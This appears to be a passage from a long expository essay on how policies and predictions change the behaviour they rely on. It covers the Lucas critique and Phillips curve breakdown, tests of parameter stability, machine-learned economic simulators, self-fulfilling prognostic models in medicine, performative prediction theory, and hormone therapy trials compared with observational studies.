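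Two facts favour the explanation based on expectations. Friedman and Phelps published it before the curve broke down, so they did not fit it to the outcome. The breakdown also began before the first oil shock. Unemployment was about the same in 1971 as in 1963, but inflation was 3 points higher. However, this evidence comes from one country's history and gives little indication of how large the same problem would be for another policy or model.

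### A worked example

Suppose that unemployment in an invented economy follows the rule

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

with every figure in per cent. The central bank has aimed at 2% inflation for many years, so people expect 2%, and actual inflation varies a little around that by chance. An economist who plots the records will find that they lie exactly on the line

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation

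According to this line, inflation of 6% would bring unemployment down to 3%. The central bank follows the advice. Suppose also that after each year people move their expected inflation rate halfway toward the actual rate.

| Year of new policy | Inflation | Expected inflation | Unemployment | Forecast from original line | Forecast from line re-fitted each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
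| 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 4.5 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 5.5 | 4.75 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 6 | 5.75 | 4.88 | 3 | 4.75 |

The advice works in the first year, because people still expect 2% inflation. Unemployment then climbs back towards 5% and settles there once everyone expects 6% inflation. The country ends up with three times its old inflation and the same unemployment as before. To hold unemployment at 3%, the central bank would have to keep inflation 4 points above what people expect, which in this economy means 6%, then 8%, then 10%, and so on indefinitely.

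Unexpected inflation really does reduce unemployment here, so confounding didn't cause this failure. The central bank could have confirmed the effect by experiment. If it had set inflation each year by drawing a random number between 0 and 4, people would have kept expecting 2%, and the results would have fallen on the same line. But such an experiment measures the effect of a surprise under the existing policy regime, meaning the rule that a policymaker follows and that people learn and take into account. The central bank needed to know the effect of changing the regime. So even interventional data can fail to measure the effect a policymaker needs to know.

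### Lucas's argument

Lucas showed that the problem was a general one and lay in the way economists evaluated policy. The standard method described the economy by an equation of the form

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

Here yₜ describes the state of the economy in period t, including output, prices and unemployment. The variables in xₜ come from outside the model and include policy choices such as tax rates. εₜ is a set of random shocks, and θ is a set of fixed numbers, like the 6 and the −0.5 in the fitted line. Economists chose the form of F in advance and estimated θ from past data. To evaluate a policy, they used the equation to simulate the economy under the future values of x that the policy implied, then compared the results with those of other policies.

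These comparisons are valid only if θ stays the same whichever policy the government chooses. Lucas argued that it generally would not. The equations inside F describe decisions, such as how much households spend and how much firms invest. To make these decisions sensibly, people need to predict future income, prices and taxes, which they do by watching how policy has worked so far. The estimated θ therefore reflects the expectations people held under the old policy. Simulating a new policy with the same θ assumes that those expectations would stay the same even as the policy changed future income, prices and taxes.

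In the worked example, the 6 in the fitted line is 5 + 0.5 × 2, where the 2 is the old expected inflation rate of 2%. When people come to expect 6% inflation, the 6 becomes 5 + 0.5 × 6 = 8.

The slope can change too, as Lucas showed with a small model of his own. Sellers in many separate markets each see the price of their own product but not the general price level. When a seller's price rises, the cause may be stronger demand for the product, which is a reason to produce more, or general inflation, which is not. Sellers therefore respond to only a fraction of any unexpected rise, and the best fraction is

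τ² / (σ² + τ²)

where τ² measures how much prices vary between markets and σ² how unpredictable the general price level is. If the two are equal, sellers treat half of the surprise as real. If an erratic policy makes σ² three times as large, they treat a quarter of it as real, and the same burst of inflation raises output half as much. Data from a period of steady policy would show a reliable trade-off, and a government that tried to exploit it with erratic policy would weaken it.

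Friedman and Phelps had predicted that a permanent change in inflation would leave average unemployment unchanged. Economists had tested this prediction with simulations of the major models, and the results uniformly contradicted it. Lucas considered these tests irrelevant because the simulations assumed that the parameters θ were fixed, which was the assumption in dispute.

His alternative was to treat a policy as a rule instead of a list of future actions:

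xₜ = G(yₜ, λ, ηₜ)

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ(λ), εₜ)

The numbers in λ describe the policy rule, such as how strongly the central bank raises interest rates when inflation rises, and ηₜ is random variation in policy. The notation θ(λ) shows that behaviour depends on the rule, so economists have to find out how θ changes with λ. Lucas thought this was feasible for rules that the public understands, but not for a series of unannounced decisions, because an outsider cannot predict how people will interpret them. He concluded that policymakers who want to forecast the public's response must tell the public what rule they are following.

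### Why the forecasts stayed good

Lucas acknowledged "the unquestioned success of the forecasters" and expected further improvement. But he argued that the features of their models responsible for this success had nothing to do with evaluating policy, and that simulations from the same models could, in principle, give "no useful information as to the actual consequences of alternative economic policies".

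If θ were fixed, small forecast errors would imply reliable simulations. Lucas pointed out that forecasters did not behave as though θ were fixed. They rarely used data from before 1947, although more data should always help to estimate a constant. They often re-estimated their equations, and when an equation had recently been predicting too high, they lowered its intercept by the average error. These intercept adjustments explained why the actual forecasts from the Wharton model, a leading model of the time, were better than those its published equations produced.

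Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott had recently proposed a description of the economy that suited these habits, in which θ drifts at random:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + ηₜ₊₁

(Here η is the random step in θ, not the variation in policy.) The best way to forecast in such a world is to rely on recent data and keep correcting the estimates. Next quarter's forecast will be good, because θ moves little in a quarter. Over many years the steps add up, and uncertainty about a policy's results grows without limit. A model can therefore give good short-term forecasts and worthless long-term simulations. Lucas added that some of the drift probably came from people adapting to changes in policy rather than from chance.

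The last column of the worked example shows how a forecaster can predict well and still give bad policy advice. Each year the forecaster resets the intercept so that the line passes through the latest result. From the second year on, the errors are 1 point, then 0.5, 0.25 and about 0.13, which would impress anyone judging the forecaster on recent accuracy. But the latest line implies that 10% inflation would cut unemployment to 2.9%. That would be about right for one year, but wrong by 2 points if 10% inflation became a lasting policy.

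Some economists have concluded that simulations of small policy changes can be trusted. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) considers a current method that predicts a policy's effects from the economy's past responses to policy surprises. If the central bank keeps surprising people in the same direction, they will notice and change their behaviour, and the past responses will no longer apply. But the paper repeats an argument by Eric Leeper, Christopher Sims and Tao Zha that people may take a long time to notice a modest change, and that the past responses still apply until they do.

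Lucas had anticipated this defence and called it false and misleading. He argued that some policies change behaviour at once, such as an income tax surcharge announced as temporary, and that harm still counts when it arrives slowly. Phillips curves had roughly forecast the first phase of the inflation of his time, but not the later worsening of the trade-off. His second point means that a good prediction for a few quarters is a poor reason to adopt a policy, even if the effects of a small change are predictable for that long.

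### A tax credit with two different effects

Expectations can also make a policy more powerful than a simulation suggests. An investment tax credit refunds part of what firms spend on new equipment. Governments often want the credit to be temporary in a recession, because firms that expect it to end have a reason to buy sooner. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated the credit's effects in 1967, in work that Lucas considered the best of its kind, but their method treated every tax change as permanent and so left out this incentive.

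Lucas worked out the size of the difference. Let q be the chance that a government without the credit introduces it next year, and p the chance that a credit already in force continues. The effect of switching the credit on, relative to the effect of a permanent credit, is

[1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ)] / (r + δ)

where r is the annual cost of capital and δ the share of equipment that wears out each year. Lucas took r = 0.14 and δ = 0.15 from Hall and Jorgenson. For a credit that firms expect never to end (q = 0, p = 1), the ratio is 0.29 / 0.29 = 1. For one that is absent for five years on average and then lasts for one (q = 0.2, p = 0), it is 1.31 / 0.29, or about 4.5. If the credit came and went every other year, the ratio would be about 7.

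These figures assume that firms adjust their equipment fully within a year, and Lucas expected a more realistic delay to make the ratio somewhat smaller. Even so, the same credit could have several times the effect, depending only on how long firms expect it to last. Records of how firms responded to past credits are not enough to predict the effect of a new one, because they do not show how long firms expected those credits to last.

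### Do the parameters shift in practice?

The critique led many economists to rebuild their models around "deep" parameters, which describe people's preferences and technology and should not change with policy. These forward-looking models include explicit expectations of the future, and the people in them choose what is best for them under whatever policy is in force. The older, backward-looking models relate each variable only to past values. If Lucas was right, a change in policy should make the older models fail but not the newer ones.

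Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, tested this on US data from 1966 to 1997. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, changed its approach in October 1979, when its new chairman, Paul Volcker, set out to bring inflation down. An equation for the Fed's interest rate decisions, fitted to the years before the change, had a typical error of 0.77 percentage points in those years and 1.85 afterwards. Estrella and Fuhrer then tested whether the equations for inflation and output had also changed. The table gives p-values, the probability of seeing differences at least as large as those observed if the equations had not changed. A value below 0.05 is usually taken as evidence of a real shift.

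| Model | One break, in 1979 | Breaks in 1979, 1982 and 1987 | One break, date unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward-looking | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Forward-looking | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Forward-looking, with persistent shocks | 0.002 | 0.01 | below 0.001 |

At the dates when policy was known to have changed, the backward-looking model appeared stable, while the forward-looking models with deep parameters did not. The backward-looking model also fitted better. After 1979, its one-quarter predictions of inflation had a correlation of 0.93 with actual inflation, compared with 0.64 for the better of the two forward-looking models. However, a search over all possible dates found a break in the backward-looking model around 1983.

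Estrella and Fuhrer give two reasons why a model with supposedly deep parameters can fail. It may misdescribe what people want or the limits they face, or it may misdescribe how they form expectations. Either mistake can make the parameters shift when policy does. Lucas had shown that a model needs parameters that do not depend on policy, but establishing that a particular model has them takes evidence.

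The success of the backward-looking model is also a weaker defence of the 1960s menu than it may seem, because the model already includes Friedman and Phelps's objection. Its equation for inflation includes inflation in each of the previous four quarters, with weights that add up to about 0.98. Past inflation in effect stands in for expected inflation, much as in the worked example, where people learn from what has just happened. A lasting rise in inflation therefore has almost no lasting benefit in this model.

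Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, explored why the shifts were so hard to find. He simulated economies in which the critique was true by construction, because people looked ahead, knew the central bank's rule and recognised a new rule immediately. Each simulation covered 30 years under one rule and 30 years under another. The change in the rule was about as large as researchers think the Fed's was around 1980. Rudebusch then fitted a backward-looking model to the data and applied a standard test for a shift in its parameters. He repeated this 5,000 times for each combination of economy and rules.

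When nothing has changed, the test should falsely report a shift in 5% of samples. In the economies where the parameters had shifted, it detected the shift in a median of 6% of samples, and never in more than 15.8%. So a result like the one for the backward-looking model in 1979 is weak evidence that behaviour stayed the same. But the shifts were also small in practical terms, since the fitted models responded to shocks in nearly the same way whichever rule had produced the data. This suggests that an analyst using them to compare similar rules would not have made large errors.

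That reassuring result depended heavily on how strongly spending responds to interest rates. In the most forward-looking of Rudebusch's theoretical examples, doubling that response increased the variation in one key parameter from 0.28 to 0.42. More importantly, he left out shifts in the equations' constant terms, such as those a change in the inflation target would cause, calling them an obvious effect of the critique. In the worked example, only the constant changes. His finding therefore applies to changes in how a central bank reacts to events, but not to a decision to run permanently higher inflation, which the Phillips curve seemed to justify.

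Estrella and Fuhrer also warn that a model that passes any such test because it was stable through past policy changes may still fail after a new kind of change.

### Machine-learned and simulated economies

The same problem can affect the neural networks that researchers now train to predict how an economy will develop. Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, tested this in artificial economies, where the true effect of a new policy is known. The economies came from DSGE (dynamic stochastic general equilibrium) models, the main family of models that economists built in response to Lucas. Xu trained several kinds of network on data from one policy and tested them under another. The table shows the results for a transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, though Xu did not test a language model. Errors are in standard deviations of the training data, and they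 were below 0.1 under the old policy.

| New policy | Error after training on the old policy only | Error after training on many policies |
|---|---|---|
| Higher and more persistent government spending | 2.91 | 0.30 |
| More generous unemployment benefit | 4.23 | 0.15 |
| Lower cost of starting a firm | 15.11 | 0.30 |
| Central bank reacts more strongly to inflation | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Central banks also react to the exchange rate | 0.18 | 0.18 |

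The first three policies move the economy into conditions it had never been in, such as a much larger number of firms. The last two keep it near familiar conditions, and the errors stay small, which fits Rudebusch's finding about changes in central bank rules. The large errors therefore come partly from ordinary extrapolation beyond the training data, and not only from a change in people's expectations. Both problems are equally harmful to someone who wants advice, and neither shows up in a test on data from the old policy.

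Training on many policies nearly removes the large errors, but Xu qualifies the result. The added training data covered the range of policies in the test, so the networks did not have to predict the effect of a policy unlike any they had seen. The data also came from the same model that supplied the right answers. No real economy has a record of what would have happened under dozens of other policies, and if the model that generates such records is wrong, a network trained on them will be wrong in the same way.

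In *Economic World Model*, Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on a survey of US households from 2014 to 2018 to predict how much each household would spend and work, then connected the simulated households through standard economic equations. The system forecast output, consumption and capital for 2024 to within 0.8% when given the state of the economy in 2023, but it did not predict the slump of 2020.

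The researchers also used the system to simulate policies, including a large early increase in government debt. They kept the households' decision rules fixed, an assumption Lucas rejected, so a simulated household could respond to a change in its income only as households had under the policies of 2014 to 2018. The system predicted that the borrowing would raise output by 0.1% in the short run, while an established model in which households plan over their whole lives predicted a fall of 0.5%. Neither this comparison nor the forecast for 2024 can show which model is right because, as Mi and colleagues state, nobody has observed the true answer.

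A language model then chose tax policies by trying them out in the simulation. By 2025, simulated output was 8.9% higher than when the language model chose without the simulation. The gain came mostly from lower income taxes, which led the simulated households to work more. Real households might not do the same, and a system that searches for the best policy in a simulation may choose one that looks best only because of an error in the simulation.

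Machine learning can also model how behaviour changes with policy. *Equilibrium World Models* (Schaab and Scheidegger, 2026) uses neural networks to solve structural economic models, in which people's decisions must be the best available under the policy in force. The method enforces this requirement in rare and hypothetical conditions as well as ordinary ones. The network therefore computes what people would do under a new policy instead of copying what they did under the old one. Its answers are only as good as the economic model, however, which brings back the problem that Estrella and Fuhrer found.

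A third approach uses language models to simulate the people a policy affects. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a small language model the roles of 100 taxpayers and a tax planner, and suggests that such simulations could be used to test policies before anyone adopts them. In principle this could avoid the Lucas critique, because a simulated taxpayer can read about a new policy and reconsider its choices. The evidence is mainly that the results agree with economic theory, for example that the tax schedules are close to those theory recommends. This does not establish that simulated taxpayers change their behaviour as much or as quickly as real ones would. The paper notes that labour responds instantly within each simulated tax year.

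*EconAgent* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024), another simulation built with language models, reproduces patterns such as the Phillips curve. The fitted line in the worked example also reproduced the curve, but it gave the wrong answer about a lasting rise in inflation. A harder test would be to announce permanently higher inflation to the simulated workers and firms and see whether the curve shifts as it did in the 1970s. Even if it did, the result would be hard to interpret, because language models were trained on many accounts of that decade and might be repeating its outcome. A policy change from after the model's training data ends would make a better test.

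## Theory: forecasts that change the outcomes they predict

People change their behaviour in response to forecasts, as Lucas's households and firms did in response to policy. Drivers who hear that a traffic jam is expected may take another road, which makes the jam less likely. A doctor who expects a patient to die may withhold treatment, which makes the death more likely. The forecast is then one of the causes of the outcome, so comparing the forecast with the outcome no longer shows whether using it was a good idea.

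### Radiotherapy for the wrong patients

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because of the side effects, the hospital decides to treat only those likely to live longest. Its researchers use past records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model predicts a lower chance of survival for them, and the hospital stops treating them.

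But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones. The hospital now gives radiotherapy to the patients who gain nothing from it and withholds it from those who would benefit. The untreated patients die sooner than before, as the model predicted, and the model distinguishes survivors from non-survivors even better than it used to.

In small cell lung cancer, doctors use prognostic scores such as the Manchester score to avoid giving patients with a poor outlook a treatment that seems futile. Withholding the treatment harms these patients if it would have helped them, which the score does not measure.

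Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful if using it leaves some group of patients with worse outcomes than under the old treatment policy. They call it self-fulfilling if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before. AUC measures only how well the model ranks patients, so a self-fulfilling model's predicted probabilities need not come true, and the model can also help patients.

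### A worked example

Suppose the hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours (group A) and 100 with fast-growing ones (group B). In group A, 80% survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. In group B, 50% survive with it and 20% without it. The hospital has always treated everyone, so the model correctly predicts 80% for group A and 50% for group B. Under the new rule, the hospital treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 60%.

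| | Before: survive | Before: die | After: survive | After: die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| Group B | 50 | 50 | 20 | 80 |
| Total | 130 | 70 | 100 | 100 |

Thirty more patients die. We can calculate the new AUC with a formula from the paper's 2023 preprint. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show there that, with only two groups, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who come from the group with the higher forecast and the share of deaths that come from the other group.

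- before: ½ × (80/130 + 50/70) = ½ × (0.615 + 0.714) = 0.66
- after: ½ × (80/100 + 80/100) = 0.80

Anyone who monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

Calibration does break, because the model still predicts 50% survival for group B when only 20% survive, and 130 survivors in total when there are 100. The usual remedy is to re-fit the model to recent data. The new version predicts 80% survival for group A and 20% for group B, which match the actual survival rates, and its AUC is still 0.80, so it passes both tests of accuracy. But 20% is even further below the treatment threshold, so group B stays untreated and the extra deaths continue.

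The hospital has also stopped producing the data that could reveal the mistake, because no patient in group B gets radiotherapy any more. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) gives a similar example with ECMO, a machine that does the work of failing lungs. Suppose a hospital denies ECMO to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, which excludes patients who have had a stem-cell transplant. If the technology later improves enough to save these patients, the hospital will not find out, because none of them receive it.

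### What a change in AUC can mean

Now suppose the reverse of the worked example, in which the hospital had never treated anyone and 80% of group A and 20% of group B survived. If the hospital then used the model to choose the patients at highest risk of death and treated them, survival in group B would rise to 50% and thirty fewer patients would die, but the AUC would fall from 0.80 to 0.66. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might withdraw it.

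Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out what a change in AUC implies in each possible case:

| New rule | Past practice | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients with a good forecast | Treated everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat patients with a good forecast | Treated no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients with a bad forecast | Treated everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients with a bad forecast | Treated no one | Harm | Benefit |

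The AUC rises when the gap between the two groups widens, and the new rule changes the treatment of only one group. In the top row, patients with a bad forecast have lost their treatment and nothing has changed for the others, so a wider gap must mean that the patients with a bad forecast are doing worse.

They also proved that if a treatment never lowers anyone's chance of survival, and the rule gives it only to patients with a good forecast, the AUC cannot fall. If a hospital that used to treat everyone adopts such a rule, its AUC will not drop, however many patients the change harms. The result holds whether or not the model was accurate to begin with, so good performance on past data does not rule out this harm.

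The proofs assume that the model uses a single yes-or-no feature, that the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Real hospitals rarely meet these conditions, and the researchers recommend the table only for reviewing models already deployed without a proper evaluation. In simulations that kept these assumptions but varied the size of the treatment effect, some harmful models had a rising AUC even when the treatment effect was not extreme, and for some the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

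### Calibration before and after deployment

Their other main result is that a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment is not useful for treatment decisions. In group B, the forecast of 50% was correct when everyone had radiotherapy. For it to remain correct after the hospital stops treating the group, half of the untreated patients must survive too, so radiotherapy must have made no difference to the group's survival rate. A model therefore stays calibrated only if nobody's treatment changes, or if treatment changes only where it has no effect on the outcome.

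The result covers only the outcome that the model predicts, so "not useful" is too strong. Suppose the hospital used the forecasts to treat only patients at high risk of death. It would stop treating group A, where 80% survive either way. The model would stay calibrated, nobody would die as a result, and 100 people would avoid the side effects, which is what the hospital wanted. But the hospital could not have learned from the forecasts in advance that this was the safe group to leave untreated.

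### Evidence from cardiac arrest

Researchers cannot easily measure how often forecasts harm real patients in this way, because nobody can observe what would have happened if treatment had continued. The best-studied case is coma after cardiac arrest, where most deaths follow a decision to withdraw life support because the prognosis is poor. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (2025) examined 2,391 comatose patients, of whom 1,431 died after doctors limited or withdrew life support. A panel of 38 experts reviewed these deaths and judged that 913 patients, or 64%, would have had some chance of recovery with continued treatment. These judgments cannot be checked against real outcomes, and "some chance" may mean a small one.

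*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) separates "transformative" prophecies, which change the outcome, from "operative" ones, which change only how it comes about. If doctors withdraw life support because they predict a patient will die, the prophecy is transformative if the patient would otherwise have survived and operative if the patient would have died anyway. In both cases the hospital records a predicted death followed by a death, so doctors can't learn from the records how often their predictions were wrong.

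One way around this is to study patients whose treatment continued. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed 101 people in Germany who were still comatose three days after a cardiac arrest and stayed on life support for at least four weeks. After a year, 68 had a poor outcome, including 43 who had died. Nobody with two or more unfavourable test results in the first two weeks had a good outcome. Single early tests were less reliable. Doctors had tested the eye reflexes of 29 patients with a good outcome in the first week, and five of them had shown no reflexes.

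The researchers also looked at 39 patients they had excluded because doctors withdrew life support early. These patients' test results were at least as bad as those of the patients with poor outcomes, which suggests that most of the forecasts for them were right. Goetze and colleagues conclude that self-fulfilment is unlikely to be the main reason the tests predict so well, though they cannot rule it out, and the study is small. The two studies are compatible, because a combination of tests can be reliable even if doctors often withdraw treatment on weaker evidence.

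### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general framework for "performative" forecasts, which influence the outcomes they predict. In the main example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Machine learning normally assumes that data come from one fixed distribution. In this framework the distribution depends on the model. If θ stands for the numbers that define a model, D(θ) is the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from deploying it, or in causal terms the distribution after an intervention that sets the model to θ. The error that a model makes in actual use is its performative risk:

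PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z drawn from D(θ)

Here ℓ measures the error on one case, such as the squared difference between forecast and outcome. Changing θ changes both the forecasts and the outcomes, which makes the best model hard to find.

A model is performatively stable if, once it is deployed, no other model would have a lower error on the resulting data. Refitting it to that data returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's error on the data that its own deployment would produce.

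Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated re-fitting leads to a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the error measure is sufficiently smooth and curved. Otherwise, the model may never settle. Suppose an event always happens when its forecast is below 50% and never happens otherwise. A forecast of 0% produces data in which the event always happens, so re-fitting changes the forecast to 100%. The event then never happens, so re-fitting changes the forecast back to 0%, and the cycle repeats forever.

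Neither stability nor optimality means that the people affected do well, as the hospital's rule shows. The table gives the average squared error in group B for three possible forecasts, taking into account how each forecast affects treatment.

| Forecast for group B | Radiotherapy? | Actual survival | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 20% | 0.16 |
| 50% | No | 20% | 0.25 |
| 61% | Yes | 50% | 0.26 |

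The 20% forecast is stable and has the lowest error of any forecast, partly because outcomes are easier to predict when most patients die. The hospital would save the thirty patients only if the forecast were above 60%, but that forecast would be wrong because only half of treated patients survive. Re-fitting the model would lower the forecast to 50%, and the hospital would stop treating the group again. Greater accuracy cannot fix this, because the problem is that the hospital uses predicted survival to decide whom to treat.

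The error measure can instead reward good outcomes, for example by counting deaths. That would favour the forecast of 61%, but the number would then serve only to trigger treatment, not to predict the outcome. As *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out, the framework also has no case in which nobody deploys a model. It therefore cannot define the effect of deployment, which the hospital needs to know and which here is thirty deaths.

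### Calibrated forecasts can still be poor

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because publishing a forecast could make it false. In 1954 Herbert Simon and, separately, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved that a forecast can remain correct after people react to it, but they did not show how to find such a forecast efficiently.

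Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives an algorithm that learns to make calibrated forecasts, overall and within many groups chosen in advance. It works no matter how forecasts influence outcomes, even if a tiny change in a forecast has a large effect. The remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of cases observed. The algorithm must sometimes choose at random between forecasts.

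Perdomo also proved that such forecasts can have the largest possible error. Suppose an event's probability is always one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. No single forecast is correct. But if a forecaster picks at random between 50% and a very slightly higher number, the event will happen about 51% of the time after the first forecast and 49% of the time after the second. These rates average to about 50%, which nearly matches both forecasts, so the forecasts are calibrated on average. Their squared error is about 0.25, the highest any forecast could produce here. A forecast of 0% would have an error of only 0.01, because the event would then happen 1% of the time.

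Perdomo's result is consistent with the finding that a model calibrated before and after deployment changes nothing that matters to the predicted outcome. That finding applies only to an unchanged model, whereas Perdomo's method learns from the outcomes its own forecasts produce. Calibration after re-fitting is therefore very weak evidence that a model helps people, because a suitable algorithm can achieve it whatever effect the forecasts have on them.

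### Consequences for monitoring

Van Amsterdam and colleagues reviewed guidance on AI in medicine from the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency, and found that the proposed monitoring after deployment centres on predictive performance. In the worked example, such monitoring would have flagged poor calibration once, but not again after the model was re-fitted.

That first alarm is useful if someone investigates it before re-fitting the model. The original model reflects how patients fared under the old policy, so comparing its 50% forecast with the 20% survival rate in effect compares outcomes before and after deployment. Hospitals could make the same comparison directly by tracking deaths and treatments in each group. But staffing, the severity of cases or other factors may have changed at the same time, so the comparison cannot show that the model was responsible.

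A randomised trial can show how using a model affects patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and not to others, then comparing how their patients fare. Cooper and colleagues proposed something similar for the pneumonia models in 1997.

Another option is to randomise the forecasts themselves. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) asserts that predictions about people are always performative, but a forecast that nobody acts on changes nothing, so each case needs checking. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning "yes" or "no" predictions by coin toss and testing whether outcomes differ. If the outcome occurs with probability a after one prediction and b after the other, the minimum number of cases in each group is about

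N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

For group B, where survival is 50% or 20% depending on the forecast, N is about 20. If the forecast moved survival only from 50% to 48%, N would be about 4,800. With N cases per group, the test would detect the effect only about half the time, and an 80% chance of detection takes about twice as many cases. The method also assumes that forecasts affect everyone equally, so it could miss a model that helps some patients and harms as many others. And giving doctors random forecasts about dying patients would often be unethical.

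Developers also update models far more often than anyone can run trials. Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, use data from a trial of earlier models to calculate a range for the effect of a new one. They assume, among other things, that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one. Trial data can sometimes refute this assumption but never confirm it. They also assume that predictions do not affect what they predict. That is reasonable for a diagnosis, since the model's output does not change whether a patient has pneumonia. The assumption fails for the hospital's survival forecasts, because whether a patient in group B lives depends partly on the forecast.

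## Trials and natural experiments: what happened to advice drawn from correlations

Causal theory shows that a reliable predictor can be a poor guide to action, but it doesn't show how often this happens. To find out, researchers compare advice based on correlations with the results of randomised trials or natural experiments, in which an outside event such as a rule change largely determines who gets a treatment. In three well-known cases, the advice did badly. Careful observational studies did better in broader comparisons covering more than a hundred trials.

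### Hormone therapy and heart disease

Doctors have long prescribed oestrogen, alone or with a progestin, for hot flashes and other symptoms of menopause. In the 1980s and 1990s, studies that followed large groups of women found less heart disease among hormone users. One of the largest was the Nurses' Health Study, which began following more than 100,000 American nurses in 1976. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* cites a 1998 pooled analysis in which women taking oestrogen alone had 0.70 times the risk of coronary heart disease of women not taking hormones, and those taking the combination had 0.66 times the risk. Many doctors concluded that the hormones protected the heart. US prescriptions had already risen from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992, partly because of hoped-for benefits like this one.

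The Women's Health Initiative, a US research programme, tested the combination of estrogen and progestin in a trial. Women aged 50 to 79 were randomly assigned, 8,506 to the hormones and 8,102 to a placebo. *Risks and benefits of estrogen plus progestin in healthy postmenopausal women* (2002) reported the results. After about five years, women on hormones had developed heart disease at 1.29 times the rate of women on placebo, whereas the observational studies had suggested a reduction of about a third. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 1.02 to 1.63. The absolute harm was small, about seven extra cases of heart disease a year for every 10,000 women. Strokes were also more common, at 1.41 times the placebo rate.

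A companion trial tested oestrogen alone in 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy. *Conjugated equine estrogens and coronary heart disease* reports 201 heart attacks and coronary deaths among women on oestrogen and 217 among women on placebo. The difference could easily be due to chance and is much smaller than the 30% reduction in the observational studies.

Confounding was an obvious possible explanation, because women who took hormones tended to be healthier and better off than women who did not. But the observational studies also had a problem with timing. *Point*, an article on study design, explains that the combined hormones raise the risk of a heart attack mainly in the first years of use. The studies started with women who were already taking hormones, most of whom had passed through that period, so women who had a heart attack soon after starting hormones were largely missing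 from the comparison.

Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose 100 women with fragile arteries start taking hormones and 100 similar women do not. Without hormones, 10% of those who have not yet had a heart attack have one each year. Hormones raise this to 40% in the first year and have no effect afterwards.

| Year | Heart attacks with hormones | Heart attacks without |
|---|---|---|
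| 1 | 40 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 8.1 |
| 4 | 4.9 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 6.6 |
| Total | 61 | 41 |

In this example, hormones cause 20 extra heart attacks. Suppose each group also includes thousands of women with healthy arteries who never have a heart attack. A study that began in year 2 would find a third fewer heart attacks among users than among non-users every year, because the hormones had already harmed many of the women most at risk.

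Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008), in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, reanalysed the Nurses' Health Study as if it were a series of trials. In each one they compared women who had just started hormones with similar women who had not, and counted every heart attack from that point on. Women who started hormones had 1.42 times the risk of the others in the first two years and 0.96 times over the whole follow-up. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, but they are much closer to the trial's results than the earlier figures from the same nurses were. The researchers attributed most of the conflict to differences in how long the studies followed women after they started treatment and how long after menopause the women started.

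Prentice, Langer and colleagues made a similar comparison in *Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease*, using 53,054 women whom the Women's Health Initiative had followed without assigning treatment. After they accounted for confounders and time since starting hormones, their results for heart disease were close to the trial's. The two studies show that the records contained much of the information needed to reach the trial's result, and that the original analyses compared the wrong groups of women. But both teams knew that result when they chose their methods, so the studies do not show that anyone would have reached it before the trial.

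The trial also did not settle the matter for every woman, because its participants averaged about 63, more than a decade older than most women are when they start treatment for symptoms. In Hernán and colleagues' analysis, the risk ratio was 0.84 for women who started within ten years of menopause and 1.12 for those who started later, though chance could account for the difference. Doctors now give much more weight to timing. Drug Topics' *FDA Removes Black Box Warning on 6 Menopausal Hormone Therapy Products* (2026) describes evidence of better outcomes, including fewer deaths, when women start before 60 or within ten years of menopause.

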